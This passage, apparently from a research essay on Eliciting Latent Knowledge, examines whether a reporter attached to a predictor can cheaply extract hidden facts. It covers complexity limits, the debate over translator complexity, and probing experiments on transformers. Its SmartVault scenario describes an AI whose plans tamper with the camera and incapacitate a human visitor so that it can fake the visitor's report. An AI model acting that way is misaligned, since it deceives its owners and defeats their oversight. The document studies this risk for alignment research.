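In practice the network may be too small to represent the posterior, or training may not find the best settings. Rare observations are also a problem. In ten million samples, an observation with a probability of one in a billion appears 0.01 times on average, so the network's answer for it is an extrapolation from other cases. The extrapolation may be good if similar observations have similar causes. But the network returns a number even when the extrapolation is poor, so the failure is harder to notice than in rejection sampling, which returns no samples when it fails.

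The method also needs samples that include the hidden variables. The SmartVault's predictor trains on real footage, which contains later frames but no label for theft. Its training therefore amortises inference from past frames to future ones, and does not directly reward inferring anything else.

### Amortised inference in language models

The usual kind of language model is *autoregressive*, which means it produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and computes each token's probability from the tokens before it. Conditioning on the beginning of a text takes no extra computation, since the model continues from there. Conditioning on something later in the text is harder. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) gives the example of the probability that a text ends in the word "love". An exact calculation has to add up the probabilities of all such texts,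 and with 50,000 possible tokens and a length of 20 there are about 2 × 10⁸⁹ of them. If every token were independent of the others, the calculation would be a single lookup, but the model could not produce coherent text.

Pachet and Roy (2026) proved in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* that exact conditioning is #P-hard even when the only requirement is the text's length. In their construction, the model first writes one random bit for each variable of a formula. The text ends there if the bits satisfy the formula and otherwise continues for one more token. Every next-token probability is easy to compute. The probability that the text ends right after the last bit equals the probability that Y is true in the Bayesian network for that formula. Anyone could estimate this probability to within 0.01 by generating 18,445 texts. But computing it exactly is hard, and so is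 producing any text of the required length when solutions are rare.

Filling a gap in the middle of a text is a practical case of the same problem, because the words after the gap constrain what can go into it. Pachet and Roy observe that working systems do not condition a fixed model exactly. Many train or fine-tune a separate model to fill gaps. This is a form of amortised inference, in which each training example is made by cutting a passage out of a finished text and using that passage as the correct answer. The resulting model is fast, but its outputs can differ from what the original model's probabilities imply, and there is no general guarantee that it can produce every valid completion.

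Better training would narrow that difference in many cases but cannot always remove it. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) proves that if P ≠ NP, there are an efficient autoregressive model and an efficient yes-or-no check such that no efficient autoregressive model can produce exactly the texts from the first model that pass the check.

### Why training cannot remove the limit in general

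After training, a neural network is a *circuit*, a fixed arrangement of arithmetic steps that turns an input of a given length into an output. A problem belongs to the class *P/poly* if, for every input length, some circuit of polynomial size solves it. The definition doesn't limit how hard the circuit is to find, so it allows any amount of data and computation during training.

For one family of networks, such a circuit would have to decide whether logical formulas have solutions. With 100 variables there are 1,293,600 possible clauses of three different variables. A Bayesian network that contains all of them, each with a switch that turns it on or off, has about 3.9 million nodes. Observing the switches selects any formula made of these clauses, and the network's output can be true exactly when that formula has a solution. Precomputation ought to help here, because the network stays the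 same and only the observations change. But if circuits of polynomial size could answer these questions for every number of variables, then every problem in NP would be in P/poly.

Most computer scientists believe that this is false. If it were true, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level, by a theorem of Karp and Lipton. The belief is somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP, because it covers even circuits that no efficient procedure could find. It applies to compiled forms as well as to trained networks. It also applies to models that write out their reasoning before they answer. A model that writes 10,000 tokens first amounts to a circuit about 10,000 times as large, and the circuit's size is still polynomial if the number of tokens is.

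This argument, like the hardness theorems for inference, does not give a size at which a particular model fails. Existing programs solve many formulas with thousands of variables by exploiting the formulas' structure, and a trained network might do the same with the cases it is given.

Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021), in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, applied the circuit argument to language models. If every text consists of a formula followed by an assignment that satisfies it, checking a complete text is easy. But to write the first value after the formula, an autoregressive model must give zero probability to any value that no satisfying assignment begins with, and identifying those values requires solving a satisfiability problem. The limitation holds however much data and computation go into training, unless the number of parameters grows faster than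 any polynomial in the length of the text.

The alternatives that Lin and colleagues consider also have drawbacks. An *energy-based* model gives a score to a whole text, so it can check the assignment, but generating texts from it may be slow. A model with hidden variables could choose the assignment first and then write a formula to fit. Generation is then easy, but computing the probability of a given text is hard because many hidden choices may lead to it. A developer could also train an autoregressive model to imitate an energy-based one. *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* (2023) describes this as compiling slow deliberation into fast responses, and cites a warning that the autoregressive model may have to be much larger or much slower.

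### One-way functions

The circuit argument doesn't rule out a trained network that does well on nearly every input it receives. For some problems, even that appears impossible. A function is *one-way* if a fast algorithm can compute it but every fast algorithm, given the output for a randomly chosen input, almost always fails to find an input that produces that output. Inverting such a function is hard on average, not just in the worst case. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would imply P ≠ NP, but cryptography relies on several candidates.

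Multiplying two large random primes is a well-known candidate for a one-way function. Training data for amortised inference is unlimited here, because a computer can keep generating products labelled with their correct factors. But if a polynomial amount of training on these pairs produced a network that found the factors even fairly often, the training and the network together would be an efficient factoring algorithm. So if factoring is as hard as cryptographers believe, the training must fail on typical products, however much correct data is available.

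*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) describes documents that each give a number and then its two prime factors. A program can produce these documents efficiently by drawing the primes first, multiplying them and then writing everything down. An efficient autoregressive model has to write the product first and then find the factors. Assuming that every efficient algorithm factors at most 1 percent of sufficiently large products, the distance between the model's distribution and the correct one is at least 0.99 for large enough numbers, on a scale where 1 means no overlap.

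If the documents gave the factors before the product, the model wouldn't have to factor anything. It could sample two primes and multiply them, and the joint distribution over primes and products would be the same. This reordering isn't possible for a model that predicts camera footage, because the frames come first and their causes may never appear on screen.

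## Whether answering can cost less than predicting

A predictor of camera footage has to infer some of the causes of what the footage shows. It does this computation whether or not anybody asks a question, and a reporter can reuse it. In the design that Christiano and colleagues start from, the reporter is a second output, or "head", attached to the predictor, and the two outputs share all the computation used to infer what is going on. How much more computation an answer takes then depends on how much of the relevant work the prediction already required.

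### Three costs

Developers train the system once, but every forecast it makes takes more computation. The *marginal cost* of an answer is the extra computation needed to answer a question after the forecast is finished.

In the three-variable vault, training means learning the probability tables. To forecast a visible diamond, the predictor adds the probabilities of the two rows where the diamond is visible, 0.99 and 0.005. Finding the probability of theft given a visible diamond then takes one division, 0.005/0.995, because the predictor has already computed both numbers. If the predictor keeps only the total, the reporter has to go back to the tables and multiply 0.01 by 0.5 again.

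Another predictor might have learned from old footage only that the screen shows a diamond 99.5 percent of the time. Its forecast would be just as good and would take one lookup. But no amount of computation on that number would give the probability of a theft, because this predictor has no world model that includes thefts. Two predictors with identical forecasts can therefore differ greatly in how much computation it takes to extract an answer, or in whether they contain one at all.

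The total compute also depends on how often people ask. The SmartVault compares many plans before it acts. If the owner asks one question about every plan, and each answer takes as much compute as a forecast, the total doubles. If the system compares a million plans and the owner asks only about the winner, that answer could take as much compute as a million forecasts before the total doubled. But a search that rewards good-looking footage may put one tampered plan after another at the top, and the owner would need a new answer for each.

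The owner can get an answer to almost any question with one extra forecast. The predictor accepts any sequence of actions, so the owner can ask what the camera would show if, after the plan, somebody took the diamond off its pedestal and tested it in front of the lens. The answer is only as good as that forecast, though, and a plan that has compromised the camera may compromise the test too. Christiano and colleagues count a person who visits the vault as one more sensor, and they worry most about a system that incapacitates the visitor and writes the visitor's report itself. If working out the answer is infeasible, the forecast of the test will also be vague or wrong, however little compute it takes.

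### What the predictor has when it finishes

If a predictor made its forecast by going through a list of every possible world, answering a question would require going through the list at most once more. As long as each world is quick to check, answering would take no more computation than predicting did.

No real predictor can store such a list. Christiano and colleagues point out that a predictor couldn't even write out its full output, which would include a probability for each of roughly 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible videos. It has to use a more compact representation, and compact representations differ in which questions they allow it to answer with little computation.

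Suppose the predictor has worked out a probability for each variable separately. The back door is unlocked with probability 0.5, and the alarm is off with probability 0.5. A thief gets in only if both are true. If one switch controls both, this happens with probability 0.5. If the alarm is off only when the door is locked, it never happens. If the two are independent, the probability is 0.25. In general, for two events with probabilities *p* and *q*,

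$$\max(0,\; p+q-1) \;\le\; P(\text{both}) \;\le\; \min(p, q)$$

and every value in this range is possible. The predictor's two numbers do not settle the question, so the reporter has to return to the network and do more inference, which may be hard.

When there are many variables, we can be nearly certain about each one and still know little about all of them together. If each of a hundred locks holds with probability 0.99, the probability that they all hold can be anything from 0 to 0.99. It is 0 if exactly one of the locks must fail and each is equally likely to be the one, and 0.99 if they can only fail together.

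Some questions need only the separate probabilities. A diamond can be in only one place at a time, so the probability that it is in the vault is the sum of its probabilities for all the positions inside. The direct translator's search through the predictor's points therefore still works. The sum fails for "Is there a robber in the vault?", because several robbers can be in several places at once. If two positions each contain a robber with probability 0.5, the probability that there is a robber in at least one of them can be anywhere between 0.5 and 1.

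Independence removes this ambiguity, but inference can still be hard. Suppose a building has a hundred doors, each open with probability 1/2 independently of the others. A hundred numbers then describe the joint distribution completely, and each arrangement of doors has probability 1/2¹⁰⁰. The owner asks how likely it is that a thief can walk from the street to the pedestal. A computer can follow the open doors in a given arrangement and check almost instantly whether there is a route. But computing the exact probability means counting the arrangements that leave a route, which is #P-hard for general floor plans.

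The same is true of the logical formulas in Cooper's proof. Their variables are independent coin flips, so a predictor that has to forecast only the flips has nothing left to infer about them. The difficulty arises only when a person asks for the probability that a formula holds. This settles one version of the cost problem in the negative, because the extra computation needed for an exact answer can be exponentially greater than the computation needed for the prediction, even when the predictor holds the complete posterior in compact form.

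Sampling greatly reduces the computation needed to answer such questions if the owner accepts an estimate. When the predictor can draw complete worlds from its posterior, the reporter can check each one for an open route and report the fraction that have one. This works for any property that is quick to check in a complete world. The estimate accounts for any dependence between the door and the alarm because every sampled world includes both.

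Whether the reporter can answer within the allowed time depends on the number of samples. By the bound used earlier for forward sampling, 1,000 worlds give an estimate within about 4 percentage points of the true probability with 95 percent confidence. If the predictor drew 1,000 worlds for its forecast and kept them, the reporter only has to check them. If the predictor draws one world per forecast, an estimate within one percentage point takes another 18,444 forecasts, far more than the "similar time" that Christiano and colleagues allow. One world is still enough to answer the narrower question of whether the diamond is there in the world that produced this forecast, which may be all that a person rating that footage needs.

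These samples must come from the posterior, which is a much stronger requirement than being able to draw worlds before any footage arrives. *Machine Learning and Complexity* (2026), a blog post on how the theory of computation applies to machine learning, distinguishes two properties a distribution can have. A distribution is *sampleable* if an algorithm can turn random bits into draws from it. It is *computable* if an algorithm can calculate the probability of any text and the total probability of all texts that come before it in alphabetical order. Every efficiently computable distribution is efficiently sampleable, but the reverse is probably false.

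The alphabetical total makes conditioning possible. Subtracting one total from another gives the probability that a text begins with "th". Dividing the probability that it begins with "the" by that result gives the chance that the next letter is "e". A model that predicts the next token can continue a prompt because it has a distribution of this kind. Conditioning on a prompt takes little computation only because the prompt comes first in the order. Exact conditioning on other properties of a text can be #P-hard, as Pachet and Roy proved for conditioning on length. For a video predictor, the next frame comes next in the order, but the underlying theft has no place in it unless developers add the theft to the training data.

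### One encrypted message and three predictors

Suppose the vault's camera films a thief's phone, which displays a 1,000-letter message encrypted with a 128-bit key. The owner asks what the message says.

If earlier footage showed the sender typing both the message and the key, the predictor can forecast the encrypted letters by running the cipher forwards. The reporter then copies the message from the predictor's input or intermediate calculations, which takes almost no extra computation. If the footage showed the message but not the key, the predictor can't forecast the encrypted letters. It may also have dropped the message from its later calculations, which don't use it, but the reporter can still read the message from the original footage.

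Suppose the camera shows only the encrypted letters, and nothing later on screen depends on what they mean. Forecasting is easy, because the phone will keep displaying the same letters until the thief puts it away. The reporter would have to break the cipher to answer the question. Trying all 2¹²⁸ keys at a billion a second would take about 10²² years, and no known method of breaking a good cipher is close to practical.

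The encrypted text nevertheless determines the answer. A random letter carries about 4.7 bits of information, while a letter of ordinary English carries perhaps 1.5. Decrypting with a wrong key gives an effectively random string, and the chance that a random string of 1,000 letters is sensible English is around 1 in 2³²⁰⁰. There are only 2¹²⁸ keys, so almost certainly just one of them gives a readable message. If the sender had instead used a *one-time pad*, a random key that is as long as the message and never reused, every message of that length would remain possible. The posterior would equal the prior, and a reporter could answer correctly at once by reporting what thieves' messages usually say. With the shorter key, the message can be determined in principle, but finding it is infeasible.

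A predictor might also have to forecast the encrypted letters one by one. The main result in *Machine Learning and Complexity* is relevant to this task. It concerns *pseudorandom generators*, which stretch a short random seed into a long string that no efficient test can tell from a truly random one. If an efficient model predicts these strings at least as well as the uniform distribution does, then the model is essentially the uniform distribution. This holds however much training it took to find the model's weights. The result assumes that the model gives every string at least some tiny probability, which language models do.

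The argument is short if we measure fit by the average base-2 logarithm of the probability that a model gives to each string. The uniform distribution gives each *n*-bit string probability 1/2ⁿ, so it scores −*n*. A model that scores at least −*n* on pseudorandom strings must score about the same on truly random strings, because otherwise its scores would be an efficient test that told the two apart. On truly random strings, every distribution other than the uniform one scores below −*n* by an amount that measures its distance from uniform, so the model must be very close to uniform. We need the minimum probability to keep a few strings with extremely low scores from dominating the average.

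The post compares this to treating a coin flip as random because the physics is too complicated to follow. Text from a good cipher looks random in the same sense. A predictor making the best forecast it can compute will model the letters as noise, so searching its internal state for the message would be pointless. Christiano and colleagues mention encryption as a case that both the direct translator and the human simulator could fail on.

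In a third version, the recipient decrypts the message ten minutes later and holds the text up to the camera. The footage now depends on the message, so training rewards a predictor for breaking the cipher, but breaking it takes as much computation as before. A predictor that can't do it has to spread its probability over all the plausible English messages. When the text appears, its loss is around 1,500 bits higher than it would be with perfect inference, by the estimate above.

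Developers can see this failure, and it is evidence that the predictor had not worked out the message. If the forecast had shown the right text, the reporter could have read it from the forecast frames. When the camera will later show the answer clearly, either the predictor forecasts it well and the reporter can report it with little extra computation, or the predictor does not have the answer. Developers can't run this test on questions about things that never appear on camera.

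### Predicting a consequence without its cause

A predictor can forecast an event correctly without working out what caused it, as an example from number theory shows. Suppose that an operator in the vault secretly picks either one large prime or two smaller primes, which the operator then multiplies together. A screen displays the prime or the product, and then a lamp turns green if the operator used one prime and red if the operator used two. The predictor sees the number and has to forecast the lamp's color.

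Say the number is 91. By a theorem of Fermat, if *n* is an odd prime, then dividing 2ⁿ⁻¹ by *n* leaves a remainder of 1. So the predictor can calculate the remainder of 2⁹⁰ after division by 91. Squaring repeatedly, and keeping only the remainder each time, gives

| Power of 2 | 2¹ | 2² | 2⁴ | 2⁸ | 2¹⁶ | 2³² | 2⁶⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder after division by 91 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 74 | 16 | 74 | 16 |

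Since 90 = 64 + 16 + 8 + 2, the remaining step is to multiply the four matching entries, 16 × 16 × 74 × 4, and take the remainder again:

$$2^{90} \bmod 91 = 64$$

The remainder is not 1, so 91 is not prime, and the lamp will be red. The calculation doesn't use the operator's primes, 7 and 13.

For 91, finding the factors would have been just as easy. For a number with 617 digits, the calculation takes about 4,000 multiplications, which a computer finishes in a fraction of a second, but no known method can find two large prime factors on existing computers. The test has exceptions, such as 341, which is 11 × 31 even though 2³⁴⁰ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 341. Refined versions of the test are still fast and can make the probability of error as low as desired. A predictor could therefore forecast the lamp almost perfectly, even though answering "Which primes did the operator pick?"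 would take an infeasible amount of extra computation.

In the ELK report, Christiano and colleagues motivate the problem by arguing that a predictor that did not know about the tampering could not have accurately forecast what the camera would show afterwards. The lamp example supports a weaker conclusion, that a good forecast is evidence that the predictor knows the fact on which the forecast depends, here that the number is composite, but not that it knows the details behind that fact. In the vault, a predictor may have worked out that something is interfering with the camera without having worked out who is doing it or how. Knowing that there is interference would usually be enough for the owner.

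Sometimes the forecast doesn't even depend on the coarse fact. Suppose the thief replaces the diamond with a perfect fake if and only if the encrypted message orders it. The camera will show a diamond either way, so the forecast is certain and needs no inference about the message. But whether the real diamond is still there depends entirely on the message. A good cipher hides every property of a message from efficient methods, including whether it contains an order to steal, so no feasible reporter could do noticeably better than the prior.

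Unlike Cooper's construction, this example supplies a predictor that forecasts well without doing the hard computation. It also makes the hard question the one the owner cares about most. Its weak point is the predictor's training, because footage that looks the same with or without a theft does not train a predictor to model how the thief decides. The predictor would have to learn that elsewhere, for instance from thefts in which the thief left no fake and from messages that somebody later decrypted on camera.

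### The dispute over the translator's complexity

In the ELK report, Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor that represents the world in terms of low-level physics and an owner who asks how many people are in the room. The more layers of description lie between the two, from rigid bodies through molecules and atoms to fields, the more complicated the functions that the translator may need. They see no obvious upper bound, although they concede that this example could not grow forever because the physical world has only finite complexity. Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, uses the case to argue that ELK is intractable if the direct translator can be arbitrarily complex. Anyone who hopes to solve ELK therefore needs an argument that the translator can't be that complex, or has to settle for a narrower goal.

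The step from "arbitrarily complex" to "intractable" presumably relies on the fact that a training process considers reporters only up to some size and running time, so it can't produce a translator that exceeds those limits. This is right if the limits are fixed, but in ELK they grow with the predictor.

Christiano's reply uses this point. Suppose a translator always needs 0.1 percent of its predictor's complexity. A predictor with 10⁹ parameters would need a translator with 10⁶, and one with 10¹³ would need a translator with 10¹⁰. Translators would then have no maximum size, but adding one would never make the system more than 0.1 percent larger. Demski answered that he had meant complexity relative to the predictor all along, and asked why this ratio should have a limit.

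Christiano offered only "some hope" on this question. He would count something as known only if the predictor uses it to make better forecasts. The reporter might then need no more complexity than the part of the predictor that uses that knowledge, plus a term that depends only on the human's model of the world. At worst, the reporter could repeat the predictor's calculation and then apply human concepts to the result.

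The physics example shows why an extra term of this kind is plausible. The predictor already turns its atoms into camera frames. If its rendering also works from other angles, the reporter could render the view from an imaginary camera in a corner of the room and pass the picture to a model of how a person counts people. This would take one more rendering plus the effort of one person looking at a picture, no matter how many layers lie between atoms and people. A plan can't tamper with the imaginary camera, because it isn't part of the simulated vault.

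The method works only if the predictor has worked out where the atoms are, including those the real camera can't see, and a picture will not reveal a perfect fake. It also doesn't prove that translators always need little computation. Christiano and colleagues admit that they can't say precisely what a translator's functions should do, or even why we should expect such functions to exist.

Rubi Hudson, who was then in SERI MATS, a training program for alignment researchers, objected that the bound works only for information that the predictor represents explicitly. If the predictor represents the diamond's location and the vault's boundaries, for example, determining whether the diamond is inside the vault still takes an additional calculation. Hudson argues that there are arbitrarily many such calculations and that they can be arbitrarily complex. A reporter could be useless if it is restricted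 to what the predictor represents, and arbitrarily complex if it isn't.

Hudson's example is weaker than the general point. Checking whether a position lies between the walls takes a few comparisons, and a person who understands "inside" can make them, so Christiano's term for the human's model seems to cover this check. The number of possible questions doesn't settle the matter either, because a short program for addition can answer infinitely many questions, using little computation for each.

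Hudson's objection does hold for questions that a person can state but could not answer even with every fact the predictor has worked out. One example is "Which primes did the operator pick?" A person could describe in a few lines how to find them by trying every possible divisor, but on a 617-digit number that method would never finish in practice. Complexity in this exchange covers both a program's length and its running time, and here the program is short but the running time is enormous. The term for the human's model does not cover this question if it means the effort that a person could actually make. If it instead means everything that follows from the person's concepts, the question is covered, but the term no longer limits how much computation answering takes.

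Hudson also proposes an upper limit on the computation needed to answer any single question that has an answer. To find it, one splits the question into simpler ones and keeps splitting until the predictor has already answered every part. The limit is the total computation for the parts. For the question about the diamond, the parts are the diamond's location, the position of the walls and a comparison, so the limit is low. The question about the operator's primes can be split into one part for each possible divisor, but the resulting limit of around 2¹⁰²⁴ divisions is too high to be useful. Hudson concludes that the most one can hope for may be honest answers to a finite list of questions, chosen in advance for one application. Even then, some answers may be infeasible to compute, because the list might include a question like the one about the primes.

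Christiano and colleagues also limit their goal to what they call *narrow* elicitation. They want answers to questions that already mean something to people and whose right answer would be clear to anyone who understood what was happening. This excludes unfamiliar concepts and borderline cases, but not questions that take a lot of computation to answer, such as "What does the thief's message say?" Their condition for success does exclude that question, because the reporter only has to avoid giving an answer when the model unambiguously knows a better one. Christiano has accordingly said that arguments for the impossibility of ELK tend to rely on cases where it isn't clear that the model knows the answer.

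Applied to the examples so far, his bound separates them as follows:

| Question | Does a good forecast need the answer? | Extra work for the reporter | Does Christiano's bound apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the diamond inside the walls, when the predictor tracks both to forecast the footage? | Yes | A few comparisons | Yes |
| What did the sender type, when the predictor uses the message and key to forecast the encrypted letters? | Yes | Copying | Yes |
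| What does the encrypted message say, when nobody ever decrypts it on camera? | No | Breaking the cipher | No |
| Which primes made the lamp turn red? | No, only that there were two | Factoring | No |
| What is happening behind a screen that blocks the camera for good? | No | Anything from a lookup to an infeasible computation | No |

The last row comes from another of Hudson's objections. Once the predictor predicts that a screen will block the camera, nothing behind the screen affects its forecasts, so by Christiano's criterion it doesn't know what happens there. But the diamond is behind the screen, and the purpose of ELK was to learn about events the camera can't see.

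How often this happens depends partly on what the predictor has to forecast. A theft that doesn't affect the next minute of the vault's footage may affect another camera's footage a week later, when the thief tries to sell the diamond in front of it. If the predictor has to forecast both cameras over a longer period, working out whether the theft took place would improve its forecasts. If it has enough compute to do so, a reporter can reuse the result.

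## What experiments show about content that networks store but do not compute

Experiments can partly show how much of a reporter's work a real network has already done. An experimenter builds a small world whose hidden state is known, trains or prompts a network on observations from it, and looks for the hidden state in the network's *activations*, the numbers it computes on the way to its output. Some networks have computed the posterior, while others have learned two facts without computing what follows from them.

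### Posteriors that networks compute

A *hidden Markov model* is a Bayesian network in the shape of a chain. A hidden state changes at random from step to step, and each change emits a visible token. One example emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and starts again. An observer who starts watching at an unknown moment has to work out where the process is in the cycle.

Let η be the row of probabilities for the hidden states, and let T⁽ˣ⁾ be the table of probabilities of emitting token *x* while moving from one state to another. After seeing *x*, the new posterior is

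$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

where the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the example, a watcher who has seen "0, 1" is certain that the random bit comes next. A watcher who has seen "1, 0" thinks it equally likely that the fixed 0 or the fixed 1 comes next. Both give the next token even odds of being 0 or 1. But the token after that is certainly 0 in the first case and has only a 1 in 4 chance of being 0 in the second. A predictor that kept only its forecast of the next token would lose information that it needs one step later.

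In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested whether trained networks keep this information. They trained small *transformers*, the type of network behind most current language models, on sequences from hidden Markov models. They then fitted a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of activations, to the exact posteriors. One process had three hidden states, and its possible posteriors form a fractal inside a triangle. The probe recovered the fractal from 64 activations. When they shuffled the posteriors among the inputs before fitting, every predicted point collapsed to the middle of the triangle.

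Another process emits two random bits and then a bit that is 1 if they differ. It has 36 distinct posteriors, many of which give the same forecast for the next token. The distances the probe recovered between posteriors matched the true distances with an R² of 0.95, but matched differences in the next-token forecast with an R² of only 0.31. The transformer had therefore kept distinctions that did not affect its next output. The probe needed the combined activations of all the layers, so a reporter attached only to the last layer would have missed some of this information.

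These transformers were trained only on the process in question. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, ran the test on six ordinary open language models with up to 9 billion parameters. Each prompt was a sequence of 20,000 letters from one of 40 hidden Markov models, most of them newly designed. The language models' forecasts improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that, the R² for the posterior at the best layer was between 0.83 and 0.99.

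They also edited the activations, replacing the encoded posterior at the last ten positions with a different one. The forecast moved towards what the new posterior implied, but inserting a random posterior did not have this effect. The models therefore seem to use the posterior that the probe finds, although the edit may work only through the part that determines the next letter. In most cases, a simple readout fitted to the activations also forecast the next letter better than the model's own output did. A reporter with access to the activations could therefore have predicted the next letter better than a person who read only the model's forecasts.

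A high R² can overstate what a network has computed, because a probe may do some of the computation itself. Balcells and colleagues also gave the models sequences in which each letter was independent of the others or depended only on the one before. Probes still recovered a surprisingly large part of the posterior for three of the four processes they examined most closely. A related problem is that a flexible enough linear map might fit any target. To check for this, the 2026 paper *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* refits its probes to shuffled posteriors.

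Results on longer sequences make it less likely that such networks merely memorise. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025), a transformer with 2.68 million parameters stayed close to the exact posterior on sequences 2.5 times as long as those it trained on, as one would expect if it had learned the update rule.

But the update rule needs only about *m*² multiplications per token for a process with *m* hidden states, or nine for a three-state process. The results show that networks can carry out inference when it improves their forecasts and takes little computation. They provide much less evidence about inference that takes a lot of computation.

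### Many hidden parts at once

Exact inference takes more computation when several processes run side by side. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined five processes, each with a three-dimensional hidden state, and gave the transformer a single token for each combination of their outputs. A full joint posterior requires 3⁵ − 1 = 242 numbers, while five separate posteriors require 5 × 2 = 10.

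The trained transformer used the compact form. Eleven dimensions accounted for 95 percent of the variation in its activations, close to the 10 that separate posteriors would need and far below the 135 that a joint posterior would need. Larger transformers that had room for the joint posterior gave similar results.

Separate posteriors lose nothing as long as the processes stay independent given the tokens. The experimenters then broke this condition by replacing some tokens with random ones. The vault's back door and alarm show why that matters. As before, the door is unlocked and the alarm is off with probability 0.5 each, here independently. A guard's report on the pair is right 80 percent of the time and otherwise names one of the four combinations at random. If the guard reports "unlocked and off", the posterior is as follows:

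| Door and alarm | Exact posterior | Product of separate posteriors |
|---|---|---|
| Unlocked, off | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Unlocked, on | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Locked, off | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Locked, on | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The separate posteriors for the door and the alarm are both exact, at 0.9 each. But together they give "locked and on" a fifth of its true probability, because they leave out the possibility that the whole report was random.

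Within a few hundred training steps, transformers trained on noisy tokens first settled on a compact form with about 10 dimensions, even though this made their forecasts worse. With a lot of noise they later added dimensions and recovered the accuracy, but with 20 percent noise they stayed close to the compact form. If large predictors do the same, their activations would let a reporter answer questions about single variables with little computation, but could mislead it about combinations of them.

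Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the case where exact inference takes a lot of computation, but it is still not very close. Updating 243 joint states takes at most about 59,000 multiplications per token, which is trivial for a computer, and the training sequences in the main experiments were only eight tokens long. As Shai and colleagues pointed out in 2024, making the hidden process much larger would make the exact posterior intractable, so experimenters could no longer compute the answers they need to check a probe.

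### Two facts and no conclusion

Language models can store the premises of an argument without computing its conclusion. Suppose a model learns from one document that Russ is married to Hay, and from another that Hay was born in the city of Showing. "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" is a *two-hop* question because answering it takes two lookups in a row.

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) trained four models from Meta, Alibaba and OpenAI on 693 invented chains like this one. For 450 chains, the training data also included the two-hop question and its answer, both with and without written reasoning, so that the models could learn to combine facts. The other 243 were for testing. All four models recalled the single facts and did well on the two-hop questions when they wrote out the intermediate step, but their accuracy was no better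 than chance when they had to answer immediately. The two models whose answer probabilities the experimenters could measure gave the correct city no higher probability than a random answer from the test set.

The computation that produces the first token does not reach the answer, but the model can answer after writing "Russ is married to Hay", which takes only a handful of extra tokens. This failure therefore has nothing to do with NP-hardness. Balesni and colleagues suspect that the models learn to produce "Hay" as an output in a form that does not work as the input to another lookup. Writing the name out solves the problem because the model then reads it like any other word.

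The models could also combine facts without written reasoning if both facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. In another experiment, the experimenters taught Llama 3 8B only the first fact, for example that an invented woman's favorite programming language is Scala. The second fact, such as who created Scala, came from the model's ordinary training. The model answered about 20 percent of the two-hop questions correctly. It recalled more than 99 percent of the first facts and about 65 percent of the second, so it would have answered roughly 64 percent correctly if it had always combined the facts it could recall.

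Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, controlled the entire training text. They trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, some of whom also appeared in text that combined two facts. The best mixtures of training text gave these accuracies:

| Question | People who appeared in combined text | Everybody else |
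|---|---|---|
| One fact | 99% | 82% |
| Two hops | 76% | 1% |
| Three hops | 1% | 1% |

These figures are for a GPT-2 model, and a Llama-style model did about as well. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the extra text taught associations about particular people instead of a general way to combine facts. They also argue that increasing model size would not solve the problem, because two-hop accuracy without the extra text stayed near 1 percent as models grew from 124 million to 774 million parameters.

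Much larger models seem to have raised the limit. In informal tests with newly written questions and no reasoning tokens, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, could sometimes manage four or five hops, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol managed two or three. In one series, each question added a step to the beginning of the previous one. Astra's accuracy fell from 100 percent to 70, 62 and then 20, while Sol's never got above 30 percent.

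These questions are about real people and places, so the facts they combine may have appeared together in training, which leaves room for shortcuts. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, therefore remove questions whose starting point and answer may have appeared in the same training text. Shortcuts probably don't explain all of Astra's lead, since many of its questions were unusual combinations somebody had just made up. The older failures thus reflect particular models and training methods, and a reporter for a newer model may find more conclusions already computed.

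A single pass through the network is still limited. Balesni and colleagues cite proofs that a transformer without written reasoning can solve only problems in TC⁰, a class that fixed-depth circuits can solve. They add that nobody knows how much this restricts models with more than a hundred layers. Training may be the tighter constraint. Yao and others, cited by Karmim and colleagues, report that the training data needed to answer *k*-hop questions without written steps grows exponentially with *k*. With written steps, a *k*-hop question takes only *k* lookups.

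### The same fact in the other direction

Even a single fact can be hard for a model to retrieve in the reverse of the order it was trained on. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 on invented statements such as "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne". The largest version supplied the right name for 96.7 percent of questions that gave the description, but the right description for only 0.1 percent of questions that gave the name. Models trained on statements that began with the name failed in the opposite direction. Given the description, they assigned the correct name no higher a probability than a random name.

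GPT-4 had a milder version of the problem with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but given those parents, it could name the celebrity only 33 percent of the time. The experimenters call their explanation of this gap tentative because they did not know what text GPT-4 was trained on.

A questioner could get around the gap by asking only forward questions. To find Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, one could ask GPT-4 for the parents of each person on the list of 1,000 celebrities and stop at the match with Tom Cruise. Answering one backward question this way takes up to 1,000 forward questions, and that number grows only in proportion to the number of candidates. Storing all the replies would make every later question of this kind a single lookup, just as compiling a Bayesian network does.

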